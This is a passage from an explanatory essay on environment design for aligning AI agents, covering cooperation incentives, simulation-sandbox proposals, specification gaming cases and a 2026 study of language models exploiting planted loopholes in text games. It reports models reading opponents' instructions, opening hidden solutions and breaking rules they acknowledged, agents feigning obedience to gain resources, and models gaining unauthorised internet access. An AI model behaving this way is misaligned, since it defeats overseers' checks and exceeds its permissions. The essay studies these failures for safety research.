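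These worlds also had almost no inherited differences for selection to act on, and such differences were part of what made Tierra and PolyWorld informative. No new agents were born in the simulated towns. On the grid, some agents lived and others died, but every agent in a population ran on the same model with the same basic instructions, so a successful parent had no better program to pass on.

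## Designing environments to align agents

The language models in those towns and grids already had habits learned elsewhere. A more ambitious approach, environment design, is to shape agents' values from the start by choosing the world they evolve or learn in, instead of scoring their behaviour. Some AI safety researchers hope this could produce agents that care about others.

Designing the environment is appealing partly because agents tend to learn whatever is useful to them. *Making alignment a law of the universe* gives the example of multiplication, which helps with so many goals that any sufficiently advanced AI able to learn will probably acquire it. Good values don't arise by default in this way, but a designer might be able to build a world where treating others well is as useful as multiplication is in ours.

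### Worlds that make cooperation pay

In evolution, helpful behaviour can spread if helpers meet each other more often than they would by chance, which suggests a way to design environments that align agents. Suppose that a helper gives up 1 unit of food to provide its partner with 3, and that half the population helps. If partners meet at random, everyone receives 1.5 units on average but only helpers give up food, so selfish agents leave more descendants.

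Now suppose that helpers meet a helper 70 percent of the time, and selfish agents meet one only 30 percent of the time. A helper gains 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 units per meeting, and a selfish agent gains 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. In general, helping pays if

$$b\,(p_h - p_s) > c$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the partner, $c$ is the cost to the helper, and $p_h$ and $p_s$ are the chances that a helper and a selfish agent will meet a helper. A designer could widen the gap between these chances without scoring anyone's helpfulness, for example by keeping offspring near their parents or letting agents choose partners whose past behaviour they have seen.

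In *Multi-agent safety*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) explains why the structure of an environment might matter more than its reward function. If many agents compete for virtual food, they might learn to communicate or form coalitions to get more of it. Researchers would care much more about those skills than about the food, but the skills would come from the agents' interactions, and the reward would encourage them only indirectly.

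The same process could produce motives that are hard to remove. Ngo imagines an agent that has learned to amass resources and then gets a little extra training to run a company. It could give up the old motive, or realise that pretending to be obedient would help it amass resources later. Ngo thinks the second is more likely, because it takes only one further inference.

Ngo therefore wants to shape the agents' motives during the long early phase. Humans would give commands inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The commands would often go against what the agents already wanted, so that they couldn't obey just by following some other habit. In a later essay, Ngo suggested dividing the work between a planner, which receives detailed instructions, and a worker, which shares the planner's reward but hears only short commands. Training each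 worker with many planners, and changing the task partway through, would make it useful for the worker to keep listening.

These plans use rewards as well as a designed world. Ngo calls them "speculative brainstorming" in the introduction to *Shaping safer goals*, the series they belong to.

### Growing up in a simulation

Jake Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) describes a more detailed plan that is closer to raising children. Agents would grow up in simulated societies, probably in fantasy settings with magic instead of technology. They would know nothing about computers and so have little reason to suspect that they were in a simulation.

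The agents would start with a drive for empowerment, roughly the ability to influence one's own future. Researchers measure it by how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next. An agent that can reliably enter any of four rooms has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment over where it will be, and an agent locked in one room has none. As the agents learned to predict people, their design would gradually connect their motivation to what those people wanted, or to those people's empowerment.

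Making that connection is difficult because nobody knows in advance where in a learning brain the idea of another person's wishes will form. Cannell suggests starting with a simple built-in circuit that responds to roughly the right situations. When a learned circuit becomes active at the same times, the design can link the two and then rely on the learned one, which is more sophisticated. Cannell thinks evolution did something similar with love and fear.

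Panels of human judges would watch from outside the agents' world and score the agents' altruism. In the most demanding test, an agent that had won power over its world would choose between keeping that power and giving up its life to bring back everyone else. The plan therefore includes a written measure of good behaviour, which developers would use to compare agent designs, but the agents would never receive the scores as a reward.

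Supporters of biomimetic alignment, which looks to nature for safety ideas, point out that animals' brains mostly serve reproduction even though no animal receives a signal of how many descendants it will leave. They cite a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which each creature inherited one neural network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation as good or bad. The creature learned from these ratings. One that rated predators as good would learn to run towards them, so evolution gradually improved the rating networks.

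Evolution shows that a world can shape what its inhabitants pursue. As supporters of this approach stress, it took an enormous number of failures, and the animals alive today descend from the few lineages that didn't fail. But we can't infer from this how hard the problem would be for an engineer, because evolution solves easy problems by trial and error too.

### Whether a good world can make up for a bad reward

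The alignment researcher Alex Turner once argued that a reward function can only be judged together with the environment it operates in. A robot rewarded for how much blue its camera detects might go looking for blue objects in one environment, but if it could get hold of a blue screen, it would do better to stare at the screen forever. Alignment therefore depends on the combination of reward function and environment, which a designer has to get right. Turner has since rejected his earlier assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, and now describes reward as shaping an agent during training. The environment still matters on that view, because it determines which behaviours bring reward.

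Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the video game StarCraft II in which researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units. This reward works reasonably well against most enemies. But one race in the game has shields that grow back, and the agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

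Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI could be safe, agreed in a 2025 exchange that an agent's goals depend on both its reward function and its environment. But he argued that no environment can make up for a sufficiently bad reward function, and that every reward function in the reinforcement-learning literature is that bad for a very capable AI. Someone who found a tolerable reward function would still need to design the environment along with it.

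Byrnes expects advanced AI to keep learning after release. A mouse that has learned to associate a smell with cheese will usually unlearn this if the cheese stops coming. An agent might likewise lose what it learned in its training world, and nobody can design the real world to prevent this. He also cites identical twins, who have similar personalities even when they grow up in different families.

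The evidence from twins is weaker than the argument about continued learning. Families in the same country differ much less than simulated worlds could, and Byrnes accepts that someone who grew up in a radically different society would probably have quite different goals. The argument about continued learning suggests that the effects of a good upbringing will last only if the agent stops learning, or if its new world keeps supporting what it learned in the old one.

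In a world with births and deaths, selection can also shape the reward function, as it did in Bailey's ecosystem and for Ackley and Littman's creatures. Byrnes's objection then applies to the evolved reward, and a world that selects rewards may be harder to check than a reward someone wrote.

Some evidence suggests that better training environments improve behaviour outside those environments. Anthropic found that adding more environments aimed at alignment made its models less likely to read evidence selectively to justify their actions. The improvement appeared in a test that the company had kept out of training. This fits Byrnes's view that environments and rewards need to be designed together, since the training used both.

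### The rules as a specification

Suppose a designer builds the world of helpers described earlier and has the program count how often each agent gives food away, then pair agents with similar counts. An agent that gives only crumbs, losing 0.1 units each time instead of 1, gets the same count as a real helper. While such agents are rare, each gains 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2 units per meeting, almost twice what a real helper gains. The crumb-givers spread, and the food that made helping worthwhile disappears.

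This is an environment exploit, because the designer meant to pair generous agents with each other but the program counted gifts. If the designer counted the amount of food instead, two agents could build up excellent records by passing the same meal back and forth. The designer might then exclude gifts that are returned, and so on. Each repair brings the rule for meetings closer to a definition of cooperation, which the designer had hoped to avoid writing.

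Readers raised similar objections to Ngo's obedience training. If a program checks whether agents obey a command to jump by timing how long they are off the ground, they may learn to jump off cliffs. If agents obey a voice from the sky, their rivals also have a reason to climb a tree and shout "bring food", so selection would favour ignoring any command that didn't have exactly the usual form. Another reader worried that agents would obey only because it helped them survive and gather resources. Ngo shared this concern, but hoped to reduce it by starting the training early and choosing commands that conflicted with those motives.

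A world's rules are usually much longer than a reward function. If each rule had an independent 1 percent chance of containing an exploitable mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 10 percent in a world with 10 rules and 63 percent in a world with 100. Rules can also go wrong in combination, as they did in PolyWorld, where giving birth used no energy and carcasses were edible. Going from 10 rules to 100 increases the number of pairs that could go wrong from 45 to 4,950.

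Some of this complexity would exist even with a reward function, because an agent that has one also lives in a world with rules. Removing the reward function adds no rules, but the existing rules alone must then ensure that the agents the designer wants leave the most descendants.

Conservation rules are a good defence against some of these mistakes. If the program tracks where every unit of energy comes from and where it goes, it can catch births or collisions that create energy. It should also track other resources that organisms can turn into offspring, such as processor time and memory.

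A world can conserve its resources and still be badly designed. Food may pile up at the edge of a pond, or agents may trade crumbs for meals, without changing the total amount of food or energy. A conservation check can therefore catch resources that come from nowhere, but not resources that go to the wrong agents.

### What a designer can see

The first version of the hide-and-seek game had no outer boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, so the seekers could never find them. One team always winning is a clear sign that something is wrong. The researchers added outer walls and penalised agents for leaving the play area.

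A world without a score gives no such warning. An observer can still calculate a score without using it for selection, as PolyWorld does in its normal mode. The observer could record how fast organisms swim or how much food each one eats, and investigate any sudden jump. Organisms gain nothing by raising the score as long as it doesn't affect which of them reproduce.

That protection weakens when the designer starts to act on the number, changing the rules and running the world again after seeing something odd. Yaeger did this when PolyWorld kept producing the same dull animals, Ofria revised his test twice, and developers of physics simulations have patched one fault after another. In each case, the final population came from a world that the designer had stopped finding fault with, so the designer's satisfaction had become an unwritten objective.

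This matters most when an agent can appear to do a task without doing it. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched video clips of a robot hand and chose the ones in which it seemed closest to grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

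A designer who rejects whole worlds can make the same mistake, even if the agents never learn that anyone is watching. Suppose that every world with good agents passes inspection, and that inspectors also pass 1 percent of the worlds with bad agents because nothing looks wrong. If a fraction $g$ of the worlds that a designer tries would produce good agents, the share of accepted worlds that are actually bad is

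$$\frac{0.01\,(1-g)}{g+0.01\,(1-g)}$$

| Worlds that produce good agents | Accepted worlds that are bad |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

An inspection that catches 99 percent of bad worlds is not much use if good worlds are very rare. Trying more worlds doesn't help either, because it produces more good and bad worlds alike. A better inspection or a better way of designing worlds would help.

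Repairs to an environment can improve the odds if they address the cause of a problem. Yaeger made parents supply the energy for their children, which corrected a mistake he could have found in the rules without looking at any animals. A designer who kept changing the food supply until the animals behaved nicely would be selecting on appearance. Designers can help keep these two kinds of change separate by writing down their intentions and by running a final test that plays no part in choosing the rules. The test stops serving this purpose once the designer uses its results to make another change.

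Cannell anticipates part of this problem. Agents who believed that a god would reward them for good deeds might behave altruistically for selfish reasons, so Cannell wants worlds whose religions don't promise a reward for altruism. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts. But developers would still choose agent designs by the judges' scores, and over many rounds this could favour designs that the judges misread. Cannell concedes that examining the thoughts behind every important decision may require too many resources.

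Another part of the plan depends less on human impressions. Researchers could take everyone except the winner out of several finished worlds, including those who had died, and let them choose which winner's world to live in. These inhabitants would judge the winner by what it had done to them. However, they could also be mistaken about a winner, and developers who used their choices to pick agent designs would be selecting for agents the inhabitants like.

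### Leaving the training world

An agent that behaves well in its own environment may not behave well elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

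A common defence is randomisation, which trains agents in many versions of a world. This makes some exploits less useful, such as a swimmer's twitching that depends on a particular time step and would work badly if the time step changed from run to run. But randomisation works poorly when the versions in which the unwanted behaviour fails are rare. If the cheese is outside the corner in one maze in 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner still succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Training that stops within 0.1 percent of a perfect score could leave this behaviour in place. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90 percent of the mazes the mouse meets later, it will fail in all of those.

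Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead look for mazes in which the agent has high regret. This is the difference between the best possible expected reward in a maze and what the agent actually gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a maze, $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, and $V$ is its expected reward. The maximum is over every possible $\pi$. If finding the cheese is worth 1 point, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere. An opponent that chooses mazes to maximise regret will keep putting the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to look for it.

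An agent that comes close enough to minimising its worst-case regret will provably also do nearly as well as possible in any mixture of the mazes it could have met. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture has no such guarantee if the revealing mazes are rare enough. In experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained by randomisation, but still did so in some cases.

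The guarantee covers only worlds that the generator can produce, and it assumes a reliable reward in the unusual ones. A world without a score has no such reward, but a designer could use the number of descendants instead and look for worlds in which organisms reproduce much less than they could. This would help against local exploits, because organisms that lived off one pond's faulty edge would do badly in ponds without it. But a bully that reproduces well everywhere has low regret, so the search would never pick it out.

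Another lesson from Ofria's last repair is to measure organisms in the world where they live instead of in a separate test. For an agent that people will use, this means continuing to monitor it after release, when its mistakes can already do harm. Tests before release are still necessary, but Anthropic describes building tests that are representative of how an AI system will behave in use as an open research problem.

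Designers can also be wrong about whether a test environment is isolated. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems because someone had mistakenly left test environments connected to the internet. Cannell's plan relies heavily on isolation, since its agents must learn nothing about the outside world.

### A level generator that played favourites

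Searching for difficult worlds by hand would take too long, so researchers have built programs to generate them. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a level generator together with two players, the protagonist and the antagonist. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to improve. Nobody usually knows the best possible score on a new level, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's score as a substitute and estimates regret as

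$$\text{regret} \approx R_{\text{antagonist}} - R_{\text{protagonist}}$$

The generator and the antagonist try to increase this difference, and the protagonist tries to reduce it. Some invented scores show why this should produce useful levels, and how it can fail:

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Hard but possible | 80 | 30 | 50 |
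| Different for each player | 90 | 10 | 80 |

The generator gets no reward for a level that is impossible or easy. It has to find levels that the protagonist can't solve yet but the other player can, so the protagonist has something to learn. This works only if both players face the same level.

Dharna and colleagues recount how that condition failed when Dennis's team tried PAIRED on a simulated robot. The generator made movement harder by changing a joint's resistance while the robot moved. It appeared to learn which player was controlling the robot, because it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made things easier for the antagonist. The gap between their scores grew, but the protagonist didn't learn to move well.

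The researchers never fully worked out how the generator told the players apart. It may have detected that they tended to put the robot in different positions. The antagonist might also have made this easier by returning to positions that the generator could identify.

The generator was following its written reward, so this is specification gaming. It also depended on an environment rule that let the generator react to a player during a run. One possible fix would be to make the generator choose all the forces in advance and apply the same sequence to both players. The generator could then no longer favour one player mid-run, although it might still learn to choose sequences that suited the antagonist's style.

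Later methods have improved on PAIRED but still need a trustworthy measure of success. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier guarantees held only if training converged, and give a method that provably converges when the generator's gain is exactly the agent's loss. It beat earlier methods in two of three environments. However, a method can converge and still optimise the wrong thing.

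### Planting loopholes on purpose

A designer who doubts that inspection would catch an exploit can test this by planting one. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did so for language models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave the models 21 text games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and Battleship, along with access to a simulated file system. They planted loopholes in the files and wrote a program to record each time a model used one, so nobody had to guess from the model's behaviour whether it had.

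The games had four kinds of loophole. In single-player games, a model could find a file containing the solution, and some also had a bug in their rules. The Tower of Hanoi program, for instance, let players put a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or add text to what the opponent would see.

Roth's team tested 12 models. Each played five runs of three consecutive games in every environment and could remember the earlier games in a run. The table shows how often a model used the loophole at least once in a run:

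| Loophole | Games | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the rules | 5 | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Hidden solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0% and 56% |
| Adding text for the opponent | 8 | 3.8% | 0% and 31% |

The overall average was 17.2 percent, with models ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model that avoided one kind of loophole often used another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but used a bug in 28 percent of runs, so a designer who tested only for hidden solutions would have missed this.

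In further experiments, five of the models generally used loopholes more often as the games got harder. Explicitly telling them not to hack reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under pressure. In repeated games of Wordle, models that had used the hidden solution once almost always did so again.

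The bugs most closely resemble environment exploits, because the programmed rules differed from the rules of the game and Roth and colleagues knew exactly how. They are also the least certain evidence of deliberate cheating, since a model can accidentally make an illegal move that the program accepts. A model might open a file only out of curiosity, too. Some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, which is harder to explain as an accident.

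These agents had a task and could win or lose, so the results don't show what would happen in a world without a score. But the method would work there. A designer could put a small energy leak in one corner of a simulated pond, record which organisms use it, and see whether the people watching notice.

Planted flaws could also give a rough estimate of how many accidental flaws the observers have missed. Suppose that organisms exploit 20 planted flaws, and the observers notice 15 of these along with 6 accidental ones. If both kinds are equally easy to notice, the observers are catching three quarters of each, so the organisms are probably exploiting about 8 accidental flaws, 2 of them unnoticed. This estimate is likely to be too low, because designers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.
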